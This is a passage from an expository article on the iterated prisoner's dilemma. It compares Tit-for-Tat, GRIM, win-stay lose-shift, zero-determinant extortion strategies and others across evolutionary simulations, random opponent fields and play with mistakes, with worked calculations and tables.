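ALLD peaks in generation 11, when ALLC has almost vanished, and then declines as TFT replaces it. The strategies that Tat-for-Tit exploits also die out, but it keeps growing because by then it mostly plays against copies of itself.

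Once ALLC is gone, Tat-for-Tit and TFT average 2 points against each other and 3 against their own copies. Whichever has more than half the population grows until the other disappears, and both outcomes are stable. If the population had started with 80% TFT and 10% each of ALLC and Tat-for-Tit, TFT would have eliminated Tat-for-Tit.

Axelrod and the economist Jianzhong Wu later tested a similar case by adding Tat-for-Tit and three other strategies to the field of Axelrod's second tournament. Tat-for-Tit did not take over the population. Binmore replies that this only shows the experiment began on the other side of the dividing line.

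Only exploiters that cannot cooperate with their own copies, such as ALLD, decline as the low scorers drop out. Axelrod's argument holds for them, but it does not cover a strategy that exploits weaker strategies and still cooperates with copies of itself.

### Linster's two-state machines

The economist Bruce Linster ran evolutionary simulations with the 26 strategies ranked above, which are all the machines with up to two states. In *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, he argues that including every such machine avoids a possible bias in Axelrod's second tournament, whose entrants knew TFT had won the first and may have submitted similar strategies.

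Binmore reports that, from a wide variety of starting mixes, the population settled into a mixture that was more than half GRIM. GRIM, not TFT, therefore leads this field under evolution as well as on points.

If all the remaining strategies are nice, each earns R against every other and the shares stop changing. GRIM's share then reflects the lead it built while there were still defectors to punish and victims to exploit, so a majority of this kind is weaker evidence about forgiveness than it seems.

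Linster also repeated Axelrod's evolutionary simulation of the second tournament, using endless matches instead of finite ones. According to Binmore, the results were close to Axelrod's, but several strategies survived, and TFT, the most numerous, made up only a little more than one-sixth of the population. Axelrod had found TFT most numerous in five of the six starting mixes he tried. Linster explored the starting mixes systematically and found TFT most numerous only about a quarter of the time.

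Binmore argues that a simulation of this kind can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by switching strategies. The game has many such equilibria, and different starting mixes can lead the population to different ones. TFT's lead from one starting mix, such as equal shares for every entry, is therefore weak evidence that it is the best strategy.

### When new strategies keep arriving

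The competitions so far only remove strategies from the original field, but evolution also produces new ones. Game theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, in a population that uses it, any sufficiently small group of invaders with a different strategy scores less than the natives.

TFT fails this test. Linster describes a proof by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum that no strategy without randomness passes it in the endlessly repeated game. They invade TFT with a mixture of suspicious copycats and tit-for-two-tats. TFT averages 2.5 against a suspicious copycat, while tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the copycat's opening defection and averages 3. TFT and tit-for-two-tats earn 3 against each other and against their own copies, so tit-for-two-tats scores higher overall.

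That invasion can't happen among two-state machines, because tit-for-two-tats needs three states. Linster therefore uses a weaker condition than full stability. Some sets of strategies can keep out every mutant allowed in the field and may last for a very long time, even though the strategies' shares within the set keep changing.

Mutation also brings back strategies that defectors can exploit. In a population of nice strategies, ALLC earns as much as TFT or GRIM, so it can spread by chance. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that cooperative populations typically break down this way. Reciprocators drift towards leniency, and defectors can then exploit them. Cooperation starts to recover with a small cluster of TFT-like mutants, which can invade ALLD because they do well against each other.

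In Nowak's simulations, players compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and tend to copy whoever earns more. With 1,000 players and a 1% chance of mutation, the 16 memory-one rules that choose C or D after each outcome, with a small chance of doing the opposite, do not reach full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The 65,536 rules of the same kind that remember two rounds reach the maximum payoff in every game tried.

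Binmore reports that in simulations by the economist Daniel Probst, which included mutation and machines of almost unlimited size, strategies like TFT did well at first but exploiters triumphed in the long run. Tat-for-Tit is the simplest of these exploiters. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, by Binmore and Samuelson, shows that a population consisting entirely of Tat-for-Tit is viable under a modified definition of stability.

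Tat-for-Tit's opening defection works as a signal. An opponent that also opens with D gets cooperation from round 2 on, while one that opens with C may be exploitable. Larger machines can use longer signals.

Simon DeDeo and John Miller of Carnegie Mellon University expected TFT to win when they let machines evolve, DeDeo writes in the Nautilus essay *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* Instead, the dominant machines opened with a fixed pattern, such as C, D, D, C, D, C. They then cooperated permanently with an opponent that played the same pattern and defected forever on any other. TFT doesn't play this pattern, and it died out along with the rest. In one run, a single machine dominated from about generation 300 to 450. Copying errors then built up in the pattern until the machine's descendants no longer recognised each other, and cooperation collapsed.

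Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found similar results in a larger study, *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, which calculated how likely each of 164 strategies was to take over a population from another. The strategies that best resisted invasion used such opening handshakes, and some of these handshakes evolved without anyone designing them. The best invaders were strategies trained to earn the highest total payoff.

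*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel, presents a model in which high levels of cooperation can evolve without a reciprocal rule like TFT. Players need only recognise an opponent over several encounters and vary their willingness to cooperate from one opponent to another. The model does not rank memory-one strategies, so it is not evidence for or against TFT being the best of them, but its populations can also end in more than one way. BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press summary of the work, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One reached almost total cooperation and stayed there, and the other collapsed into selfishness.

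## What if strategies may choose at random?

The 26 strategies ranked above always give the same reply to the same outcome. More generally, a memory-one strategy can cooperate with any probability after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. Written as those four probabilities in order, TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0), GRIM is (1, 0, 0, 0), WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1), and tossing a coin every round is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

If the opponent is equally likely to use any such list of probabilities, ALLD and GRIM each average 3.00 points per round at the standard payoffs, and TFT averages about 2.22.

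### From cycles to a stationary distribution

A match with random replies need not settle into a repeating cycle. But each round determines the probabilities of the outcomes in the next, so the match is a Markov chain with four states. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the first player's probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes, and q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄ the second player's, with each player's own move listed first.

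| Last round | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1−q₁) | (1−p₁)q₁ | (1−p₁)(1−q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1−q₃) | (1−p₂)q₃ | (1−p₂)(1−q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1−q₂) | (1−p₃)q₂ | (1−p₃)(1−q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1−q₄) | (1−p₄)q₄ | (1−p₄)(1−q₄) |

The subscripts 2 and 3 are swapped in the middle rows because a round that is CD for one player is DC for the other.

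If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the shares of rounds spent in the four states settle at the same values whatever the opening moves were. These shares are the stationary distribution, which one more round of play leaves unchanged. They go into the same formula as before: R·v(CC) + S·v(CD) + T·v(DC) + P·v(DD).

Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, credit this method to a 1989 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. They also solve the equations in general and find that the payoff against a fixed opponent is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in p₁ to p₄, so there is no need to simulate the match.

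Suppose TFT meets an opponent with the probabilities (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25). TFT's move comes first in each state.

| Last round | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the long run the match must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The match leaves CC in a tenth of the CC rounds and enters CC from half of the DC rounds, so CC is five times as common as DC. It leaves DD in a quarter of the DD rounds and enters DD from half of the CD rounds, so DD is twice as common as CD. CD and DC are equally common, because TFT defects as often as its opponent. The shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are therefore 5/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 2/9, and TFT averages (15 + 0 + 5 + 2)/9 = 2.44, as does its opponent.

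### The average against every opponent

Now the opponent's four probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing exactly 0 or 1 is zero, so almost no opponent is completely predictable, and opening moves do not affect the long-run averages of ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GRIM or WSLS.

Against ALLD, an opponent uses only q₂ and q₄, and it cooperates in a share q₄/(q₄ + 1 − q₂) of the rounds. Swapping the values of q₄ and 1 − q₂ gives an equally likely opponent whose share of cooperation is 1 minus the first's. For example, opponents with q₂ = 0.5 and q₄ = 0.25 cooperate a third of the time, and those with q₂ = 0.75 and q₄ = 0.5 cooperate two-thirds of the time. Opponents therefore cooperate half the time on average, and ALLD's average score is (T+P)/2 = 3.

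The same argument works for ALLC with q₁ and q₃. Its opponents also cooperate half the time on average, so ALLC scores (R+S)/2 = 1.5.

Two facts determine the answer for TFT. CD and DC are equally common in every match it plays, and CC and DD are equally common over the whole field. The second fact follows from swapping the labels C and D. A player who copies the other's last move still does so after the swap, so TFT remains TFT. The opponent (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄) becomes (1−q₄, 1−q₃, 1−q₂, 1−q₁), which is just as likely to occur. For instance, the opponent in the example above becomes (0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), and its match against TFT has CC in 2/9 of the rounds and DD in 5/9, the reverse of before.

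TFT's average is then a mixture of (R+P)/2 = 2 and (S+T)/2 = 2.5, so it must lie between them. The weight on 2.5 is the share of rounds in which the two players' moves differ, which against a given opponent is

2 / (2 + q₂/(1−q₁) + (1−q₃)/q₄).

The average of this over all opponents is about 0.44, which puts TFT at about 2.22.

ALLD beats TFT here at any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. ALLD averages (T+P)/2, while TFT averages a mixture of (R+P)/2 and (S+T)/2. Both of these numbers are smaller than (T+P)/2, because R is smaller than T and S is smaller than P, so any mixture of them is smaller too.

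TFT also scores slightly below the field's average. Swapping the labels C and D for either player leaves the field unchanged, so all four states are equally common when two random strategies meet, and the average score is (T+R+P+S)/4 = 2.25. TFT and its opponent make the same move (CC or DD) in 56% of rounds instead of 50%. This raises TFT's score only if R + P is larger than S + T, but at the standard payoffs R + P is 4 and S + T is 5. Nowak derives a formula of the same form for two other strategies. Their moves differ from a random opponent's in about 59% and 51% of rounds, so the first scores higher exactly when S + T is larger than R + P.

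Every opponent in this field has some chance of defecting after mutual cooperation, so GRIM eventually meets a defection and from then on scores like ALLD, with a long-run average of 3.00. The defection usually comes soon. Of the opponents that open with C, only one in 200 gets through a 200-round match with GRIM without defecting.

GRIM scored 3.23 among the 26 strategies because some of them never defected first. It loses that advantage in the uniform field, so it no longer outscores ALLD.

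WSLS averages about 2.47, a quarter of a point more than TFT, because its opponents cooperate in 56% of rounds, while TFT's opponents cooperate in 50%. No strategy that replies without randomness averages more than 3.00. Those that average 3.00 include GRIM, ALLD and the strategy that cooperates once and then always defects.

This field avoids one complaint about the 26, that some of them play rigid patterns such as strict alternation, but it has a different bias. Half of the opponents answer mutual cooperation with a defection at least half of the time, so steady cooperation is almost impossible whatever a player does. This hurts TFT and GRIM, whose good matches all depend on steady cooperation. Drawing the probabilities uniformly is also a choice, and strategies close to TFT are rare in this field only because they occupy a small corner of the space of four probabilities.

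### Strategies that tie the two scores together

Allowing randomness adds strategies that have no deterministic counterpart. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in their proof.

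William Press, a computational scientist, found the first of them by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recalls that his search program kept crashing at points that all lay on one plane. The program assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score, which is not true on that plane. The physicist Freeman Dyson then worked out the general equations in a day.

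There is a shorter proof than theirs, which Akin, in *The iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, takes from Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. Follow one player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. After CC, the player has just cooperated and now does so with probability p₁, a change of p₁ − 1. After CD the change is p₂ − 1. After DC and DD, where the player has just defected, it is p₃ and p₄. The probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so the changes average out to zero:

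(p₁−1)·v(CC) + (p₂−1)·v(CD) + p₃·v(DC) + p₄·v(DD) = 0.

This holds against any opponent, including one with a long memory. For TFT the four changes are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so the equation reduces to v(CD) = v(DC), and both players score the same. *Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games* (2020) shows that TFT equalises the whole distribution of the two players' payoffs as well as their averages.

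A player can also choose the four changes so that each is the same fixed combination of the two players' payoffs in that state. The equation then becomes a relation between their average scores. Press and Dyson's example is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), whose changes are −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. If the player's payoff in a state is x and the opponent's is y, the change is [(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)]/26. In CD, for instance, the payoffs are 0 and 5, so the change is (−1 − 12)/26 = −1/2. The player's average score therefore always exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does.

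Press and Dyson call this extortion, with an extortion factor of 3. The opponent can still gain by cooperating more, but for every point it gains above 1, the extortioner gains three. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 while the extortioner gets 3.73. A higher factor gives the extortioner more, up to a limit of 4.33, but the opponent then scores so close to 1 that it has little reason to cooperate. TFT belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1.

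Other zero-determinant strategies can fix the opponent's score at any chosen value from P to R. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, use (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which gives every opponent a score of exactly 2. It scores 0.75 against ALLD and 2.45 against WSLS. Press and Dyson prove that no player can fix their own score this way.

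### Stewart and Plotkin's tournament

An extortionate player never does worse than the opponent in the long run. TFT's record in the earlier round robins suggests that this guarantee is of little value. In 2012, the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested it in a tournament of 19 mostly well-known strategies, including two zero-determinant ones. *Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation for the Axelrod-Python software library, lists the rankings and notes that the original paper leaves some details of the tournament unclear.

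| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Place by average score | Place by matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1, 1/8, 1, 1/4 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous TFT | 1, 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 2 | 18 |
| WSLS | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 7 | 13 |
| RANDOM | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| GRIM | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 11 |
| JOSS | 0.9, 0, 1, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| EXTORT-2 | 8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 18 | 2 |

Tit-for-two-tats came third, so TFT finished fourth at best.

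EXTORT-2 is an extortioner with a factor of 2. ZDGTFT-2 is close to its mirror image, and its average score falls twice as far below 3 as its opponent's. It therefore never outscores an opponent, and both players average 3 only if they cooperate steadily.

When two such strategies meet, their fixed relations make the scores easy to work out. TFT makes both players' scores equal, and EXTORT-2 makes its own score twice as far above 1 as its opponent's, so when they play each other both must score 1. The same reasoning gives 3 each when ZDGTFT-2 plays TFT. The table below shows the row strategy's long-run average score in each pairing of four strategies.

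| | ZDGTFT-2 | EXTORT-2 | TFT | ALLD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.78 | **2.11** |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | **2.00** |
| EXTORT-2 | 2.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.33** |
| ALLD | 1.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.22** |

EXTORT-2 beats ZDGTFT-2 and never loses, but it ends up in mutual defection with TFT, ALLD and itself. It never cooperates after DD, so mutual defection is permanent if the opponent never cooperates after DD either. ZDGTFT-2 loses to ALLD and EXTORT-2 but still has the highest average payoff, because it earns 3 against TFT and itself and more than 1 against EXTORT-2.

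In the Edge discussion, Dyson remarked on this reversal and concluded that the strategy that is best for the score is worst for evolution, which seems wrong. As a strategy spreads, it soon meets mostly its own copies, and two extortioners earn only P from each other. Sigmund and Nowak made this point in the same discussion, and Adami and Hintze showed it in a population. Their score-fixing strategy wins every match against WSLS, 2.45 to 2, but WSLS earns 3 against its own copies and drives out the score-fixing strategy from any starting mix.

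The tournament does not show which strategy is best either. Its entries were again a chosen set that included several strategies similar to TFT, and such a set favours strategies that recover cooperation. GRIM, which ranked first among the 26, came tenth in this tournament.

### The best reply within memory-one

Press and Dyson considered one opponent at a time. In a round robin, a player uses the same strategy against everyone, so it matters more which strategy does best against several opponents at once. Glynatsi and Knight worked this out for memory-one strategies. They show that if a player knows each opponent's four probabilities, the best reply comes from a limited list of candidates. In each candidate, every one of the player's own probabilities is 0, 1, or a value at which a small change neither raises nor lowers the total score.

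Glynatsi and Knight then drew 1,000 random pairs of opponents and searched by computer for the best single reply to each pair. They measured how far each best reply was from extortion by its squared distance to the nearest extortionate strategy, a measure from *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019). The median was 0.17, the mean 0.34 and the maximum 2.47. For comparison, any strategy that always cooperates after DD scores at least 1. Many of the best replies were therefore close to extortion, but a good number were not, and Glynatsi and Knight conclude that adapting to the opponents matters more than extorting them.

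Glynatsi and Knight also appear to contradict Press and Dyson on memory. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one player, because for any long-memory strategy there is a memory-one strategy that leads to the same scores. Glynatsi and Knight compared the best memory-one reply with a strategy that also used the opponent's first two moves, for 152 pairs of random opponents. The strategy with more memory never did worse and often did better.

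Both results can be right. The memory-one substitute in Press and Dyson's proof depends on the opponent, so a player facing two opponents may need a different substitute for each. A player with a longer memory can use the early moves to work out which opponent they have met, but a memory-one player can't.

Glynatsi and Knight also give a test for whether ALLD is stable against a given set of opponents, meaning that cooperating slightly more often would not raise its score. ALLD passes this test against the uniform field at the standard payoffs. Raising its probability of cooperating after DC lowers its average at a rate of 7 − 8 ln 2, or about 1.45 points per unit of probability. After DD the rate is only 8 ln 2 − 5.5, or about 0.05, so a little cooperation there barely lowers the average. The test covers only small changes, so it does not rule out a very different randomised strategy that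 scores above 3.

### Akin's conditions for lasting cooperation

The uniform field is full of opponents that don't adapt. The mathematician Akin instead asks which memory-one strategies give an opponent a reason to cooperate forever.

He considers strategies that open with C and always answer CC with C, and he defines two grades. A strategy is of "Nash type" if no opponent can average more than R against it. Two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A strategy is "good" if, in addition, an opponent can average R only by letting the other player have R too. Given T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, a strategy that answers CC with C is good exactly when

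- p₃(T−R)/(R−S) is less than 1 − p₂, and
- p₄(T−R)/(R−P) is less than 1 − p₂.

Replacing "less than" with "at most" gives the conditions for the Nash type, though Akin excludes the strategy that always repeats its own last move. At the standard payoffs, the strict conditions require both 2p₃/3 and p₄ to be less than 1 − p₂, the chance of punishing a defection. A player can therefore safely forgive after DC and DD only up to a limit, which depends on how reliably the player punishes.

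TFT meets both conditions, since 2/3 and 0 are smaller than 1. This is because TFT holds both players to the same score, and two players can't both average more than R. GRIM is also good, because in the long run nobody can keep defecting against GRIM while it cooperates. ZDGTFT-2 meets the conditions too, since 2/3 and 1/4 are smaller than 7/8. ALLC fails because it never punishes defection.

WSLS is a borderline case. At the standard payoffs, both sides of its second condition equal 1, so it is of Nash type but not good. For example, ALLD averages 3 against WSLS, as much as a cooperator would, while WSLS gets 0.5. Generous TFT is also on the boundary, because its 1/3 chance of forgiving a defection is the largest that the first condition allows.

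*What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes limits to these results. They concern only long-run averages, so they ignore a one-off gain from an early defection. An opponent can also outscore a player who uses a good strategy, as long as both average less than R. In a population, where success is relative, that may be enough to drive out the good strategy.

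### Why an equilibrium strategy need not top a round robin

TFT's round-robin score is its average payoff against the whole field. Whether it is an equilibrium strategy depends on what other strategies earn against it. TFT can therefore hold every opponent to a payoff of 3 and still have a low average.

TFT is an equilibrium strategy because it and its opponent score equally, but the equal scores also keep its own average from rising above 3. GRIM instead holds every opponent to 3 by defecting forever, which doesn't cap its own score at 3.

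The other difference is that the opponent in an equilibrium has found the best reply, while the strategies in a round robin never change. The last column of this table assumes an opponent who has found the best reply to each strategy.

| Strategy | Akin's conditions | Average against the uniform field | Score against a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | Doesn't answer CC with C | 3.00 | 1 |
| GRIM | Good | 3.00 | 3 |
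| WSLS | Nash type only | 2.47 | 3, or as little as 0.5 |
| TFT | Good | 2.22 | 3 |
| ALLC | Neither | 1.50 | 0 |

ALLD ties for first place against opponents that never adapt, but earns only 1 point against an opponent that does. Two ALLD players are also in equilibrium, since neither can do better than defect against the other, so we can't tell much about how many points a strategy earns from the fact that it is in equilibrium.

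TFT does not get the best score against an adapting opponent either, since Press and Dyson's extortioner with a factor of 3 would get 3.73 if the opponent cared only about its own points. An opponent who understood the extortion might refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner would settle for less.

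## What if players make mistakes?

When moves sometimes come out wrong, two TFT players no longer cooperate reliably. Their long-run average falls from 3 points per round to 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. WSLS recovers from mistakes much better when it plays a copy of itself, but it loses more to ALLD than TFT does. In a round robin of all 16 memory-one rules with rare mistakes and the standard payoffs, ALLD comes first, WSLS fifth and TFT tenth.

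### Why the first move stops mattering

Suppose that each player plays the opposite of the intended move with a small probability ε, and that both players see the move actually made. TFT then becomes (1−ε, ε, 1−ε, ε) instead of (1, 0, 1, 0). Every probability is now strictly between 0 and 1, so by the Markov chain method above, the long-run shares of the four states don't depend on the opening moves. The first letter of the code therefore no longer matters, and the 32 codes reduce to 16 rules.

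Mistakes also create differences between strategies that otherwise play identically. D-CDDD is one of the four codes for ALLD, because without mistakes it never reaches mutual cooperation. With mistakes it sometimes does, and it then answers CC with C, as GRIM would. The four ALLD codes therefore become four different rules, and so do the four ALLC codes.

The opening move still matters in short matches. Yi and colleagues point out that players escape a repeating loop only after about 1/ε rounds. With a 1% error rate, two players together make about one mistake every 50 rounds, so an opening move can affect dozens of rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore keep the first move in their calculation whenever a match has a finite expected length.

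### Self-play after a mistake

The table follows two copies of the same rule after the second player defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | TFT | GRIM | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CC |
| 2 (mistake) | CD | CD | CD |
| 3 | DC | DD | DD |
| 4 | CD | DD | CC |
| 5 | DC | DD | CC |

The TFT players take turns punishing each other until someone makes another mistake, which is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation (CC) or mutual defection (DD). One mistake in either state starts a new feud. The players spend half the match in feuds, a quarter in CC and a quarter in DD. A feud alternates between CD and DC, so all four states are equally common and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both tossed a coin every round.

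Two GRIM players defect after the first mistake and return to cooperation only if both make a mistake in the same round, so their average payoff approaches 1 as mistakes become rare.

Two WSLS players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. The player who was exploited switches to D, and the player who defected by accident repeats D because it earned 5 points. Both then earn 1 point and switch back to C. Each mistake lowers the pair's combined score by 5 points, so each player averages about 3 − 5ε.

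| Rule | Average against its own copy, very rare mistakes | Average with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 2.99 |
| Generous TFT | 3 | 2.97 |
| WSLS | 3 | 2.95 |
| C-CDCC | 2.75 | 2.74 |
| TFT | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1.04 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1.03 |

Generous TFT forgives a defection with probability 1/3 at the standard payoffs, so a feud between two such players lasts three rounds on average, counting the mistake that started it.

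### What WSLS pays and gains

Against ALLD, WSLS alternates between C and D and averages 0.5 points per round, half of what TFT gets, while ALLD averages (T+P)/2 = 3.

In *The Social Life of Automata*, Sigmund (1998) writes that 2R must be greater than T+P for a population of WSLS players to keep defectors out. At the standard payoffs, 2R and T+P are equal, and mistakes give the defector the higher score. With a 1% error rate, ALLD averages 2.985 against WSLS, while WSLS averages 2.951 against another WSLS player.

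WSLS makes up for some of this against ALLC. After defecting by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake sends it back to cooperation. It spends half the match cooperating and half defecting, and averages 4, while ALLC averages 1.5. Sigmund argues that this protects a WSLS population from ALLC players, who would otherwise spread and attract defectors. ALLC can invade a TFT population, because with mistakes it averages 3 against TFT, while two TFT players average only 2.25 against each other.

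### A round robin of all 16 rules

*The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) lists the long-run share of rounds spent in each of the four states, for every pairing of the 16 rules, when mistakes are very rare. Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy had worked out these shares by a more direct method in 1995. Both studies cover all 16 rules, but they give payoffs for each pair, not an overall winner.

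None of the studies described here ranks the 16 rules by their plain round-robin average, but the ranking can be calculated from El Seidy and colleagues' table. Three of the table's entries are misprints, because they break the symmetry between C and D. The averages below use corrected values. Each rule plays all 16 rules, including a copy of itself, at the standard payoffs.

| Rank | Replies after CC, CD, DC, DD | Name | Average |
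|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDDD | ALLD | **3.00** |
| 2 | CDDD | GRIM | **2.93** |
| 3 | DDDC | | **2.85** |
| 4 | DCDD | | **2.79** |
| 5 | CDDC | WSLS | **2.70** |
| 6 | DCDC | Contrarian | **2.32** |
| 7 | DDCD | | **2.29** |
| 8= | DDCC | Alternator | **2.25** |
| 8= | CCDD | Repeats its own last move | **2.25** |
| 10 | CDCD | TFT | **2.18** |
| 11 | CDCC | | **2.14** |
| 12 | DCCD | | **1.80** |
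| 13 | CCDC | | **1.77** |
| 14 | DCCC | | **1.72** |
| 15 | CCCD | | **1.51** |
| 16 | CCCC | ALLC | **1.50** |

GRIM loses first place because mistakes end its cooperation with other nice strategies. Without mistakes, it earns 3 points per round against TFT and against a copy of itself, but with them it earns 1 against each. ALLD had no cooperation to lose, and its average is still exactly 3.00.

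TFT's low rank does not depend on the standard payoffs. ALLD and GRIM both score more than TFT in every prisoner's dilemma. ALLD does so for the same reason it does against opponents that reply at random. GRIM's lead over TFT across the 16 matches is about 4.1(T−R) + 0.5(R−P) + 2.8(P−S), and all three terms are positive.

### Generous Tit-for-Tat and win-stay, lose-shift in evolving populations

The best-known studies of mistakes measure which rules spread in a population. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund used Axelrod's payoffs to run a competition among reactive rules that choose at random. Generous TFT won. According to Discover, cooperators could take over only with help from harsher reciprocators, which later disappeared. Sigmund told the magazine that he did not want to suggest that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

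The result applies only to reactive rules, which leaves out WSLS. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund studied all memory-one rules with random replies. They repeatedly added small groups of new, randomly chosen rules to a population and let selection act. The runs varied widely, but many ended with WSLS dominating the population.

WSLS can't invade a population of defectors because it scores so badly against ALLD, so TFT or GRIM has to displace the defectors first. Once cooperation is common, WSLS has the advantage because it can correct mistakes.

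Baek and colleagues compared the two kinds of field in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. In their game, cooperating gives the other player a benefit of 1 and costs the cooperator c. Each population has 100 players, who make mistakes 1% of the time and tend to copy rules that score well. New rules appear rarely, and the study measures a rule's success by the share of time it occupies the population.

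| Field | Cost c | Most common rule | ALLD | WSLS | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reactive rules | 0.6 | ALLD | 61.9% | not in field | 27.3% |
| 16 memory-one rules | 0.2 | WSLS | 10.9% | 26.0% | 4.7% |
| 16 memory-one rules | 0.6 | ALLD | 26.6% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

ALLD was the most common of the four reactive rules at every cost of cooperation tested. When rules could reply randomly, generous rules did well if the cost was low, which agrees with the 1992 result. Random replies did not help cooperation among the memory-one rules at low cost, because WSLS already worked best without deliberately random replies.

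Baek and colleagues also give a formula that ranks all 16 rules when scores only slightly influence which rules get imitated. It adds a rule's score against itself to its average score against the field, then subtracts what the other rules earn against it and against themselves. This favours rules that cooperate with themselves. WSLS beats ALLD on this measure when c is below about 0.46, and TFT gets exactly zero in the limit of rare mistakes, so selection neither favours nor opposes it.

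WSLS does less well in plain round-robin averages than in evolving populations. In the same game with very rare mistakes, it has the highest average only when c is below about 0.25. GRIM leads between 0.25 and 0.30, and ALLD leads above 0.30. Some of WSLS's success in evolving populations therefore comes from playing mostly against its own copies once it has spread.

Newer work has not filled the gap in the rankings. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) studies how dividing players into groups affects which strategies evolve, using the same 16 rules with mistakes, alongside rules that remember three rounds.

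### Misreading the other player's move

Players can also misread each other's moves. This doesn't change the calculation for TFT, because misreading a C leads to the same D as replying to it wrongly. Misreading cannot affect ALLD, which defects whatever the other player does.

Some rules recover from one kind of mistake but not the other. Sigmund's example is contrite TFT, a three-state rule that accepts punishment after defecting by accident. Two such players quickly restore cooperation after a slip that both see. But if one wrongly thinks the other has defected, they keep punishing each other, each believing the other deserves it. WSLS recovers from a misreading the same way it recovers from a slip.

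In *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Romero (2011) studied players who each receive an imperfect private signal of the other's move. When he allowed only two-state machines, WSLS led to cooperation. Mistakes can still undermine cooperation among larger machines. In *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, Ioannou (2014) simulated the evolution of error-prone machines, which converged on ALLD once errors reached a certain level. Misreadings harmed cooperation more than slips did.

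### When players take turns

The order of moves can change which rules recover from a mistake. In the alternating game, players take turns moving. If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, each then copies the other's D, and both defect until the next mistake. They spend half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, for an average payoff of (R+P)/2 = 2.

WSLS loses its main advantage when players alternate moves. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that a slip between two WSLS players then starts a six-turn cycle in which they average 2 points. By contrast, C-CDCC, which punishes once and then cooperates, recovers within a few turns when players alternate but falls into a feud when they move together.

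Neill looked for a rule that cooperates with its own copy, exploits ALLC and resists ALLD. He proved that when mistakes are rare, no rule based on the last two turns, one by each player, can do all three, but some of his rules that remember three or more turns can. He also ran four round-robin tournaments scored by average payoff, and one of these longer-memory rules won each time. But 56 of his 63 entries came from the two families of rules he was studying, and only five were among the 16 memory-one rules, so these tournaments do not rank all 16 either.

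In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues had all 26 machines with one or two states compete. Their players do not notice their own mistakes, so a machine that starts as ALLD never switches to cooperation. "Forgiver" is their name for C-CDCC.

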